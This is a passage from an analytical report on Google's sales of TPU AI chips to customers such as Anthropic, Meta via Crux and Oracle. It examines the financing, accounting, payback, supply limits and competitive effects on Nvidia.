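If Meta signs, Crux will have only 125 megawatts left for everyone else in 2027. That is enough for roughly 115,000 Ironwoods, plenty for a bank or a startup. But a joint venture meant to bring TPUs to more customers would begin by serving mainly Meta.

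### Who sells the chips

| Customer | Date | Published size | Seller of the chips | Owner | Location | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through Google Cloud | October 2025; new contract in March 2026 | At least $121.3 billion, including services other than TPUs | None; Google rents them out | Google | Google's own or leased sites | Signed |
| Anthropic, through Broadcom | Orders in 2025; expansion in April 2026 | $21 billion of racks; about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027; $161.2 billion of leases | Broadcom | Largely special purpose vehicles | Largely dedicated sites that others run for Anthropic | Signed; most deliveries still to come |
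| OpenAI | October 2026 | None | Google, according to the reports | Presumably OpenAI | Unknown | Reported plan |
| Oracle | October 2026 | None | Presumably Google | Oracle | Oracle | Announced for 2027 |
| Crux AI | May 2026 | 500 megawatts in 2027 | Google | Crux | Sites that Crux provides | Company formed; no capacity running yet |

Google itself sells chips to Crux, to the unnamed customers who received TPU systems in the second quarter, and presumably to Oracle. In the biggest arrangement, Broadcom sells or leases out the hardware. Companies that rent from Google Cloud don't buy any hardware, and Meta wouldn't buy any from Crux either. The largest user of TPUs outside Google therefore mostly rents them, and the companies that own those chips are little known.

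The financing for these channels also comes from a small group. Blackstone controls Crux, helped arrange the June financing for Anthropic's chips, and is the only committed lender for the riskier part of the $63 billion deal. If used TPUs are worth much less than lenders expect, Blackstone could lose money on all three at once.

### One hundred customers, but mostly one

According to Haranas, Kurian said in October that Google had "100 significant TPU customers", including AI labs, financial firms and other enterprises. Kurian didn't define "significant". He said these customers start on Google Cloud, so most of them presumably rent.

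Demand could be very concentrated even with that many customers. Anthropic's 4.5 gigawatts and Crux's 500 megawatts are the only large amounts that have been published, and Anthropic has 90% of that total. If Meta signs its lease with Crux, Anthropic and Meta together will have 97.5%. The true shares are lower, because this calculation leaves out OpenAI, Oracle and everyone else who rents from Google Cloud. But those other customers would need to be very large to change the result much. If 99 of them each spent $50 million a year on TPUs, their total would be just under $5 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's average yearly minimum spending on Google Cloud.

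Demand for AI chips in general is almost as concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed AI computing contracts that AIStockWire counts, and Meta is fourth with $65.2 billion. Such tallies are rough. AIStockWire's total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, well below the $895.4 billion in Anthropic's own filing, probably because the two totals include different contracts.

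Future TPU sales depend heavily on whether Anthropic can pay. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Sean notes that it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can cover the next year even if its growth stops. Later years are harder to judge because the commitments are sized for a much larger company.

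Some of that cash came from the suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more if it meets certain conditions, as Zinner explains. Anthropic could spend that money on Google's chips, which makes the orders weaker evidence of independent demand. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that AI financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

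Anthropic's recent accounts suggest that it has ordered too little computing so far, since it had to rent more at short notice. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on two costs. The larger was $5 billion for this short-notice computing, rented at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts.

If Anthropic's growth stalled while computing was still scarce, the owners of its TPUs could probably lease them to Meta or OpenAI instead. Finding new customers would be much harder if demand fell across the whole industry, because the few companies big enough to take over gigawatts of TPUs would be cutting back too.

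## What does Google gain and give up by selling TPUs?

Selling TPUs lets Google reach customers who want the chips in their own buildings, and it brings in money sooner than renting would. But Google gives up chips that it could use for its own Gemini models or rent out for years, probably for more money in total. The trade makes much more sense if Google is short of buildings and electricity than if it is short of chips.

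### How much Google has sold

Alphabet includes sales of TPU systems in Google Cloud's revenue and has mostly described their size without giving numbers. The first-quarter figures below come from Alphabet, and the second-quarter figures come from a transcript of the July earnings call published by the investment research site AllMind. The third-quarter revenue comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the backlog and margin for that quarter come from ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026).

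| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Operating margin | Backlog | TPU system sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 billion | 63% | 32.9% | $462 billion | None yet |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% | 35.6% | $514 billion | "A small amount" of the total agreed |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36.2% | $561 billion | "A meaningful contributor" to growth |

The growth rates set a rough limit on second-quarter TPU sales. Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in July that cloud growth had accelerated "meaningfully" even without them, so the rest of the cloud business must have grown more than the first quarter's 63%. Cloud revenue a year earlier was $13.6 billion, according to Haranas's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). Growth of 63% would have brought it to $22.2 billion, which leaves at most $2.6 billion for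 TPU systems, and probably much less. The sales were still large enough for Ashkenazi to list their cost among three main reasons a $29.8 billion cost line had risen 22%.

Parekh notes that Alphabet didn't break out a number for the third quarter, and Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said only that growth without system sales was "very, very strong." Cloud revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $15.2 billion, so every $1 billion of system sales adds 6.6 percentage points to the growth rate. If the rest of the business grew by 82% again, TPU systems brought in about $3.1 billion.

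Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but Google has not yet earned. It has included TPU systems since the first quarter of 2026, but when an analyst asked in July how much of the backlog came from them, Ashkenazi gave no figure. She said in her prepared remarks that "the majority" of the backlog came from ordinary cloud contracts, and later in the same call that "the vast majority" did. TPU systems could be almost half of the $514 billion going by the first phrase, but probably a fifth at most, or about $100 billion, going by the second.

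One contract does have a published value. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that Crux AI accounts for $16.8 billion, or 3%, of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog. Some of Google's TPU revenue will therefore come from Crux AI, which Google partly owns.

The timing of the revenue is clearer than the amount. Ashkenazi expects Google to book a relatively small part of the revenue from existing agreements in 2026, with sales rising toward the end of the year. The vast majority should follow in 2027.

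### How a sale and a rental look in the accounts

Suppose Google sells a TPU system for $10 billion. It books most of the revenue when it delivers the system, although it might spread out a part that pays for later support. If it instead rents out the system for $10 billion over five years, it books $2 billion a year. The table shows the effect on an imaginary cloud business whose other revenue stays at $50 billion a year.

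| Year | Revenue with the sale | Growth | Revenue with the rental | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $50 billion | | $50 billion | |
| 1 | $60 billion | 20% | $52 billion | 4% |
| 2 | $50 billion | −17% | $52 billion | 0% |
| 3 | $50 billion | 0% | $52 billion | 0% |

The customer pays the same total either way, but the sale makes the business appear to grow sharply in the first year and shrink sharply in the second. To avoid that drop, Google would have to sell another $10 billion of systems every year, so investors ask for cloud growth without system sales. A new rental customer usually keeps paying the next year, while a buyer might not need another system for several years. The problem will be much bigger in 2027, when most of the existing orders turn into revenue, and again in 2028, when Google has to exceed 2027's revenue to show growth.

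Selling also changes when Google records its profit and recovers its spending. Suppose the system costs $6 billion to build. With a sale, Google records the whole cost on delivery and makes a $4 billion profit that year. With a rental, it spreads the cost over the system's life, at $1.2 billion a year for five years, and makes $800 million a year before paying for electricity, the building and staff. Google also spends the $6 billion at the start of the rental, and the customer's payments don't cover it until the end of the third year.

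A sale also ties up cash, but for less time. Ashkenazi said Google builds systems ahead of delivery and holds them as inventory, which reduces its cash from operations. So while the business is growing quickly, TPU sales can reduce Alphabet's cash flow before they increase it.

### What Google gains

Some customers will not move their work to Google's cloud at any reasonable price. On Alphabet's April call, Pichai said that some AI labs and capital markets firms with demanding AI programs had asked for TPUs in their own data centers. A trading firm probably wants the chips beside its market data for speed and to keep its methods private. If Google refuses to sell to such a firm, the firm is more likely to buy from Nvidia than to rent from Google, so Google loses little rental income by selling.

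A sale also lets Google use the customer's building and electricity. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Kurian considered specialized chips and power the industry's two biggest bottlenecks. Crux plans to offer 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027, which Google doesn't have to find itself. Pichai said in July that Google was "balancing" outside demand for TPUs by putting them in customers' data centers and in projects such as Blackstone's, which lets it keep more of its own computing capacity for its models and products.

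In exchange for this relief, Google sometimes has to give financial backing to the companies that provide the buildings. Rijo reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. That is more than 20 times the $4.6 billion it promised for Fluidstack's first two large sites in 2025. Google is most likely to have to pay in a slump, when it would also have trouble finding new tenants.

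Making more TPUs should lower the cost of each one, because designing a chip costs nearly the same however many Google makes. If a new generation costs $2 billion to develop (an invented figure), the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip when Google makes 2 million and $500 when it makes 4 million. The saving applies to the TPUs Google keeps as well as those it sells. Pichai mentioned economies of scale as one reason for selling and said they help Google invest in the next generation.

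Selling also saves Google from having to finance a system for five years, because a customer or Crux pays for it instead. That has become more important as Alphabet's spending has risen. In the second quarter of 2026, its free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004, and ServerNews reports that it fell further in the third, to −$9.07 billion. Long-term debt rose to $125.1 billion from $21.6 billion a year earlier. Alphabet can still borrow, and it had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, but it expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

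### Do TPUs pay for themselves faster than GPUs?

Kurian told an investor conference in September that Google's own chips earn back their cost in half the time GPUs take. Haranas's *Google Cloud CEO* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Google's payback period on all its AI servers is "less than two years."

Some coverage made the claim stronger than it was. Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, took it to mean that TPUs pay for themselves in less than a year. But Kurian compared TPUs with GPUs, and the two-year figure is for both kinds of chip together. Suppose Google spends $100 on each. If the TPUs pay back in 1.5 years and the GPUs in 3, the TPUs earn about $67 a year and the GPUs $33. Together they earn $100 a year on $200 of spending, which is a two-year payback. More generally, if the overall period is exactly two years and TPUs make up a share *s* of the spending,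 then:

TPU payback in years = 1 + *s*

If TPUs are 70% of the spending, they take 1.7 years to pay back. Their payback period gets close to one year only if Google spends almost nothing on them. The overall payback period could be well under two years, and TPUs might then pay back within one, but that doesn't follow from what Kurian said.

His claim that TPUs take half as long to earn back their cost is plausible, though he didn't explain how he calculated it. SemiAnalysis's September speeds and its estimates of hourly costs imply that a token costs Google 43% to 69% as much on Ironwood as it would on an Nvidia B200 or B300. If customers paid the same for the same work on either chip, TPUs would earn back their cost in very roughly that fraction of the time Nvidia's chips would take.

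Customers may want a discount on TPUs because moving software to them takes effort, and a discount would lengthen the payback period. Kurian's figure may also leave out the cost of designing the chips, which Google pays itself for TPUs but Nvidia includes in the price of its GPUs. Outside customers also pay more for TPUs than Google does, so Meta or Oracle may take longer than Google to earn back what they spend.

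### What Google gives up

If TPUs do pay for themselves that quickly, Google has a good reason to rent them out instead of selling them. Servers that cost $1 billion and pay for themselves in 18 months earn about $667 million a year, or $3.3 billion over five years if the rental price holds. To collect as much from a sale, Google would have to charge more than three times what the servers cost. Kurian said that five-year commitments make up most of the value of Google Cloud's infrastructure contracts, so customers have already agreed to the price for much of that income.

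On the April call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Google priced TPUs for sale when it could earn such high returns by using them in its cloud. Pichai said that Google was "opportunistic" about direct sales and judged them by the return on capital, but he didn't give a price or a formula.

Selling a TPU immediately can be better than renting it out later if Google has nowhere to put the servers. A TPU that waits a year for a building with enough power earns no rent that year, and a newer chip may have made it less valuable by then. Selling also protects Google from a fall in rental prices, because the buyer takes that risk.

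Google loses some later business when customers run TPUs outside its cloud. Kurian said in October that customers who build AI agents with Gemini also buy computing, storage and databases from Google. A company that runs TPUs in its own building can get most of those from someone else. Google earns extra on each system by selling storage, networking and software with the chips, but most of that is probably part of the original sale.

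Selling TPUs also strengthens Google's competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all develop models that compete with Gemini. In July, Pichai said Google's models needed to improve at coding by AI agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the best-known coding agents. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, argues that Alphabet now earns more by selling AI capacity to its rivals than by using it, and that the gap will grow unless its models improve radically, according to ServerNews. His claim about current earnings is hard to verify because Alphabet doesn't report how much AI adds to its $63 billion in quarterly search revenue. His broader concern is reasonable, since a rival that wins customers with TPUs could take business from Gemini for years after the sale.

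Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic, so it gets some of the benefit if Anthropic takes customers from Gemini. But this partial hedge makes Alphabet's profits less stable. Its net income fell 24% in the third quarter even though its operating income rose 30%. Xinhua attributes the drop largely to Alphabet's shareholdings, which went from a $10.73 billion gain a year earlier to an $8.66 billion loss.

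### Who gets the chips first

Google can't use the TPUs it sells, and it has been short of computing capacity for several quarters. Pichai said in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

On the July call, an analyst asked how Google divided its TPUs between outside customers and its own needs. Pichai said the first priority was having enough "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Core products such as Search and YouTube come next, he said, along with Google Cloud. Within the cloud business, Google puts serving its own models to customers ahead of supplying companies that want the bare chips. Google tries to supply those companies through other companies' data centers.

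Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* presented this as a choice between the two. The headline is a fair summary of the order of priority, but the policy wasn't new. Pichai had described nearly the same order in April. He also didn't say how many chips each group gets, so frontier development could come first and still use only a minority of them.

Google was even renting computing capacity from other companies while it was delivering its first TPU systems. Ashkenazi said in July that the rental costs would put modest pressure on profit margins. Pichai argued that the high short-term cost was worth paying to keep very large customers who would stay for years.

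Selling computers while renting others at a high price looks odd. One explanation is that Google had promised the systems to buyers with their own power supply, while its cloud customers needed capacity that was already running. Another is that it wants to establish itself as a supplier before its rivals do, even if its cloud business suffers somewhat. When another analyst asked whether Google would build a full business selling chips, Pichai declined to look that far ahead. Ghoshal quotes him as saying sales would grow with demand, but within the limits of supply and the needs of Google's own models.

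### What limits the supply

Putting TPUs in a customer's building solves Google's shortage of buildings but not any shortage of chips. Google designs TPUs, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, as it does for Nvidia and most other designers of advanced chips. The processor and its stacks of HBM then have to go side by side on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own specialized factories. A delay in processors, HBM or packaging holds up the finished chip.

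Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's HBM. The TPU 8i needs 50% more HBM than Ironwood, even though it also has more fast memory on the processor itself. The HBM needed for 3 million Ironwoods would be enough for only 2 million 8i chips. Larry Carvalho, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, says there is a memory shortage and that a company can avoid supply problems by using memory well, but the second claim is probably too optimistic for Google.

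Google also has to share the proceeds with its design partners. Besides Broadcom, Liu names the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as a partner that stands to gain from higher sales. Google doesn't publish what it pays either company per chip. A second partner should help Google bargain over design fees, but adds little to supply if the same TSMC factories make both designs.

Suppliers are more willing to expand for a customer that commits early to big orders. Rijo counts $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's filing, covering chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Outside sales make such large commitments safer for Google, since it can sell chips it doesn't end up needing. But new chip factories take years to build, and until more capacity opens, a TPU for a customer will often mean one fewer for Gemini or Google Cloud.

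### What one forecast would require

Morgan Stanley expects Google's direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). The article doesn't give the bank's assumptions. An important one is how the bank counts TPUs that reach Anthropic through Broadcom, because the total could depend on how Google and Broadcom split that revenue.

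The 2027 figure is about two-thirds of what all of Google Cloud would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, but it is possible given Alphabet's own statements. Sales of $84 billion would be 16% of the July backlog, which fits Ashkenazi's remark that the vast majority of the backlog was for other things. If TPU systems were only 10% of the backlog, they would bring in about $51 billion, and Google would need to sign and deliver more than $30 billion of newer orders by the end of 2027.

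If the Crux contract's $16.8 billion pays for TPUs to fill Crux's first 500 megawatts, Google charges about $34 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $84 billion of sales would require roughly 2.5 gigawatts of TPUs, or about 2.3 million chips if each uses as much power as an Ironwood. Google would have to get these made in addition to the TPUs it keeps.

The 2028 forecast is more speculative. Ashkenazi expected nearly all the revenue from the agreements signed by July to arrive by the end of 2027, so most of the $108 billion would have to come from later orders. Parekh shows another analyst's estimate of $138 billion for the same year, 28% higher.

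## Does the sale of TPUs threaten Nvidia's dominance?

TPU sales probably won't end Nvidia's dominance in the next year or two, but they may already help Nvidia's largest customers bargain with it. Nvidia's data center business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026. Google probably sold around $3 billion of TPU systems in its third quarter.

### How dominant is Nvidia?

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% came from data center sales, which include networking equipment as well as GPUs.

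| Quarter | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 75.0% |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |
| November 2026 to January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion | Not given | 71% to 72% |

The earlier data center figure comes from NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026). The forecast comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

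The forecast implies 12% growth in one quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Companies often set forecasts they expect to beat, and this one assumes no sales of data center chips to China, so the slowdown may not happen.

*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia has raised its forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Revenue should reach about $424 billion in the current fiscal year, so 75% growth would bring it to roughly $740 billion.

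Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is 74.8%, so it spends about $25 to make something it sells for $100. Very few hardware companies can charge that much more than their costs, and Nvidia probably couldn't either if its customers had many good alternatives.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is hard to measure by revenue, because Google and Amazon make many chips that they never sell. Those chips add nothing to chip revenue, so Nvidia's share of revenue makes it look more dominant than it is.

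Computing capacity is a better measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many AI chips each company has sold and compares the totals by computing power. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts with reported revenue and divides it among their chips. For example, if a company earned $10 billion from a chip that sold for $40,000, it sold about 250,000 of them. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at more than 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. The estimate is rough because most companies don't publish their chip sales and prices vary from customer to customer.

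At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Google was already getting most of that capacity from its own TPUs before it delivered any TPU systems to customers.

### The case for a threat

TPU sales threaten Nvidia's dominance if five things are true:

1. Large buyers can get TPUs.
2. Their software runs well on them.
3. TPUs cost no more than Nvidia's chips for the same work.
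4. Google can get many more of them made.
5. Customers buy TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips, and not in addition to them.

Large buyers can get TPUs, but there are only a few such buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips and compete with Google in the cloud, and neither is a known TPU customer. The other large buyers are Meta, Oracle and AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

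Nvidia's revenue depends less on the leading labs than one might expect from their fame. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, expects them to provide about 15% of its data center revenue this year, according to the AI-assisted translation in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). That is about $16 billion a quarter at the latest quarter's rate. If the labs moved a third of this spending to TPUs, Nvidia would lose about 5% of its data center revenue. The loss could be larger if the 15% excludes Nvidia chips that the labs rent from cloud companies.

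When Meta's talks with Google became public in November 2025, Nvidia gave its best-known public reply, posting on X that it was "a generation ahead of the industry." That claim is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's later finding that Google's Ironwood was often as cheap as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or cheaper. Google and Amazon have also now submitted benchmark results, so the remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, about rivals' missing results is out of date.

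But Nvidia may have regained its lead with Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Google's newest TPUs may be just as good, but independent tests haven't shown it yet, and a buyer who needs chips now can't wait for those tests.

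### What CUDA still protects

TorchTPU lets most PyTorch programs run on a TPU, but Nvidia's software advantage extends beyond PyTorch. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and programmers have since used it for weather models, drug design, video, databases and much else. A university or a carmaker can buy one set of GPUs for all of these, while a TPU would handle only part of the work.

Nvidia made this argument in the same November 2025 post, saying its platform was the only one that could run every AI model wherever people do computing. It also said its GPUs were more versatile and "fungible" than chips designed for particular tasks. By fungible, it meant an owner can easily switch a GPU from one job or customer to another.

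Rental prices support this. Kress said that some customers had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, which date from 2022, at up to twice the original price. An old chip can hold its value when almost any AI company can use it. Lenders have less experience with used TPUs, and Broadcom has had to guarantee part of their resale value in Anthropic's leases. But Nvidia also gives guarantees to help some of its customers borrow, so Broadcom's guarantee doesn't clearly show that TPUs are harder to finance.

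Researchers also still mostly use Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts mentions of chips in open research papers. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, while mentions of TPUs fell 7%. Apple's chips had 998 mentions. These counts are a good guide to what students and academics learn to use, but they don't reliably indicate spending, because a lab with a million TPUs may publish very little about them.

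CUDA's support for many kinds of software, such as weather models, is worth much less to the companies that buy the most chips. Anthropic needs a handful of its own models to run very well, and it can pay engineers to achieve that on several kinds of chip. When a company spends billions of dollars on inference, even a small saving can cover the cost of rewriting its software. So CUDA probably protects Nvidia's sales to thousands of smaller customers better than its sales to its largest ones.

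Nvidia could also weaken this advantage itself. Shan and colleagues report that a PyTorch feature that required a change to Nvidia's driver was stuck in the company's legal review for three months. They say Nvidia now responds more slowly to outside suggestions than AMD, Google or Amazon, and consider this bureaucracy one of the biggest risks to its position.

Nvidia is also trying to get closer to developers. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, one of Google's collaborators on TorchTPU. Kress said Hugging Face serves more than 18 million developers and 200,000 businesses. As the owner, Nvidia could make sure new models run best on its own chips, although developers could move to another site if it did this too obviously. Kress described the purchase as a way to make AI more open.

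### Can Google sell enough TPUs?

To take market share from Nvidia, Google has to increase its sales faster than Nvidia's, which are growing very quickly. Morgan Stanley expects Google's direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027, roughly seven times the current rate. The table compares that forecast with Nvidia's own, assuming that data centers still provide 93% of Nvidia's revenue.

| | Latest quarter, as an annual rate | 2027 forecast |
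|---|---|---|
| Google's direct sales of TPU systems | About $12 billion | $84 billion |
| Nvidia's data center revenue | About $430 billion | About $690 billion |
| Google's share of the two combined | 3% | 11% |

This would be a big change for Google, but Nvidia would still sell about eight times as much. Nvidia's total revenue would rise by more than $300 billion, nearly four times Google's sales. Google's share would be somewhat higher if Morgan Stanley left out the TPUs that reach Anthropic through Broadcom. Both forecasts could be wrong, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in its own.

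Google and Nvidia depend on the same few suppliers of processors and memory, so Google can't use production lines that Nvidia has already reserved. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and Kress said its supply agreements run through the end of the decade.

Nvidia can also afford to outbid Google. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter and spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, while Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in its latest quarter. Kerravala has long argued that Nvidia's strength lies more in its supply chain, systems and software than in its chips, and the supply figures fit that view well.

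Still, the suppliers have reasons to help Google. A chip factory lasts for many years, so its owner would rather not depend on one customer that could suddenly cut its orders. Google has also made large purchase commitments of its own.

Google's own demand for TPUs may limit its sales more than competition from Nvidia does, because Google gives its frontier models priority for the chips and Pichai has given no sign that he wants to change that.

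### Do TPUs replace Nvidia's chips?

Even if Google sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs, Nvidia doesn't necessarily lose any sales. As long as buyers want more chips than Nvidia can make, if one customer chooses TPUs, Nvidia can sell its chips to another.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 systems a year and Google can make 10 equally powerful ones. In the worst case for Nvidia, customers buy all of Google's systems first.

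| Systems that customers want | Nvidia's sales without TPUs | Nvidia's sales with TPUs | Sales Nvidia loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 105 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 10 |

In late 2026 the industry looked most like the first row. Kress said that every large cloud company and neocloud Nvidia serves was using all of its Nvidia capacity, and the rental price of a B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. She has an incentive to say this, but accounts from Meta and Anthropic point to the same shortage.

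However, data centers may be short of electricity as well as chips. A building with 100 megawatts of power can't run 100 megawatts of TPUs and another 100 megawatts of GPUs. If electricity is the main limit, Nvidia probably loses any site that a customer fills with TPUs. Kress said that Nvidia first supplies customers whose buildings and funding are ready, which suggests that suitable sites are scarce.

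Nvidia could lose at most roughly $175 billion in revenue to Anthropic's and Crux's published TPU plans. Those plans total 5 gigawatts, and in August 2025 Huang said that about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center went to Nvidia. The $175 billion equals 24% of the revenue Nvidia expects in its next fiscal year, but the TPUs will arrive over several years, so the share of any one year's revenue would be much smaller. Without TPUs, some of Anthropic's capacity would also have gone to Amazon's or AMD's chips.

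The actual loss is probably much closer to zero for now, because Nvidia can still sell everything it makes. But it could rise quickly if demand falls. Nvidia would then have $390 billion of commitments to suppliers, while its biggest customers would want to keep using the TPUs they own or have leased for years ahead. They could cut new GPU orders much more easily than get out of a five-year lease.

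Nvidia's sales by type of customer are weak evidence that other chips are replacing its own. Sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion, and sales to all other data center customers were $47.5 billion, up 195%. Together with the growth of the whole data center business, these figures imply that sales to the largest cloud companies grew about 71%. Those companies can switch to other chips most easily, so we would expect slower growth in sales to them if they were replacing some of Nvidia's chips. But the other group includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent Nvidia's chips to companies like Meta, so some of the largest companies' demand may be counted in that group's sales.

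Individual customers mostly seem to be adding TPUs to their Nvidia chips. Meta signed a deal for Nvidia's chips in the same month as its first reported TPU rental. According to Parekh, Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. OpenAI's reported plan to buy TPUs is in addition to that commitment.

Kress's remarks about Meta in November are the closest Nvidia has come to publicly answering Google's October announcement. She said that Meta's Muse agent, which runs on Nvidia's systems, had passed 10 million installations in the United States and Canada within six weeks, and that Meta planned to install more Rubin systems. She didn't mention TPUs in those remarks. Both companies' statements about Meta can be true, because Meta can run one product on Nvidia's chips and another on Google's, or one product on both.

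Anthropic is the best candidate for a customer whose TPUs are actually replacing Nvidia chips. It relies heavily on TPUs for training, and without them it would have needed gigawatts of other chips. But it had rented TPUs from Google for years before Google began selling TPU systems, so much of this business was already going to Google instead of Nvidia.

### How TPUs could lower Nvidia's prices

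A customer can use Google's TPUs to get a lower price from Nvidia without buying any. Suppose a GPU is worth $100 to a company, and Nvidia spends $25 to make it. With no alternative, the company might pay close to $100. If Google offers a TPU that does the same work for $80, and moving the software would cost another $10, the company should refuse to pay Nvidia more than $90. Nvidia would still make $65 at that price, so it should accept if the alternative is losing the sale. The customer saves about $10 and doesn't have to move its software.

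The threat works only if Nvidia knows that TPUs are available in large numbers and that the customer's software runs on them. Public news about TorchTPU and Meta's use of TPUs in production helps show that the software runs, but does little to show that enough TPUs are available. In a shortage, Nvidia can turn down the $90 offer and sell the GPU to the next customer for $100.

Small discounts could still reduce Nvidia's profit more than lost sales would. A 3% price cut across its data center products would reduce its revenue by about $3.2 billion a quarter, roughly the same as Google's estimated sales of TPU systems. Almost all of that would come out of profit, because the chips would cost just as much to make. If Nvidia lost $3.2 billion of sales instead, it would save the roughly $800 million it would have spent making the products.

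Nvidia's margins are also high enough that it could cut prices to compete. After a one-third cut, its gross margin would still be about 62%. But its gross profit would fall by about 45% unless it sold more chips, so it would probably do this only if it had to.

### Has Nvidia changed its prices or terms?

Nvidia has not visibly cut its prices in response to TPUs. Kress said in November that all customers pay the same prices. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia did not rule out adjusting them to the competition.

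Nvidia's falling margin appears to reflect rising costs rather than a price war. If a product sells for $100 and costs $25.20 to make, either a 13% rise in cost or a price cut of about 12% would lower the margin to 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, reports that Huang lowered the margin target to between 72% and 73% in August after Nvidia had absorbed cost increases. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links a new pricing strategy for the next fiscal year to rising costs. The new strategy therefore probably means higher prices.

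But competition could affect the margin indirectly. A company with no rivals could pass all its extra costs on to customers immediately. Nvidia absorbed some of them, perhaps to avoid giving customers another reason to try TPUs, or perhaps because it had already agreed on prices.

The evidence of a change is stronger in financing. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. In August it agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's guarantees now total $118 billion, according to 东方财富网. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of similar support, so both companies are using their credit to get their chips into data centers.

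A loan guarantee can work like a discount that doesn't appear in the price. If Nvidia's guarantee lowered the interest rate on a $100 billion loan by 2 percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue and margin would look the same, but it would take on the risk that the borrower can't pay.

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that Nvidia was investing in AI labs rather than cutting prices because price cuts would lower its margins and frighten its shareholders. It estimated that the mere threat of using TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia chips. The saving isn't a normal discount, because Nvidia got shares in return for its money, and those shares may become very valuable.

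The timing gives this explanation some support. Parekh recalls that Nvidia "sprang into action" after OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, and a new deal between Nvidia and OpenAI followed. But Nvidia had other reasons to finance OpenAI. It also supports neoclouds that have no plans for TPUs, and it says it concentrates its help on land, power and buildings. Without that help, some customers might have nowhere to put the chips they order. If Nvidia's aim was to keep OpenAI away from TPUs, it doesn't seem to have worked, since OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy some in October 2026.

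There is no public evidence that Nvidia now offers shorter contracts, easier cancellation or better delivery terms because of TPUs. Such terms are usually secret, so they could have changed without outsiders knowing.

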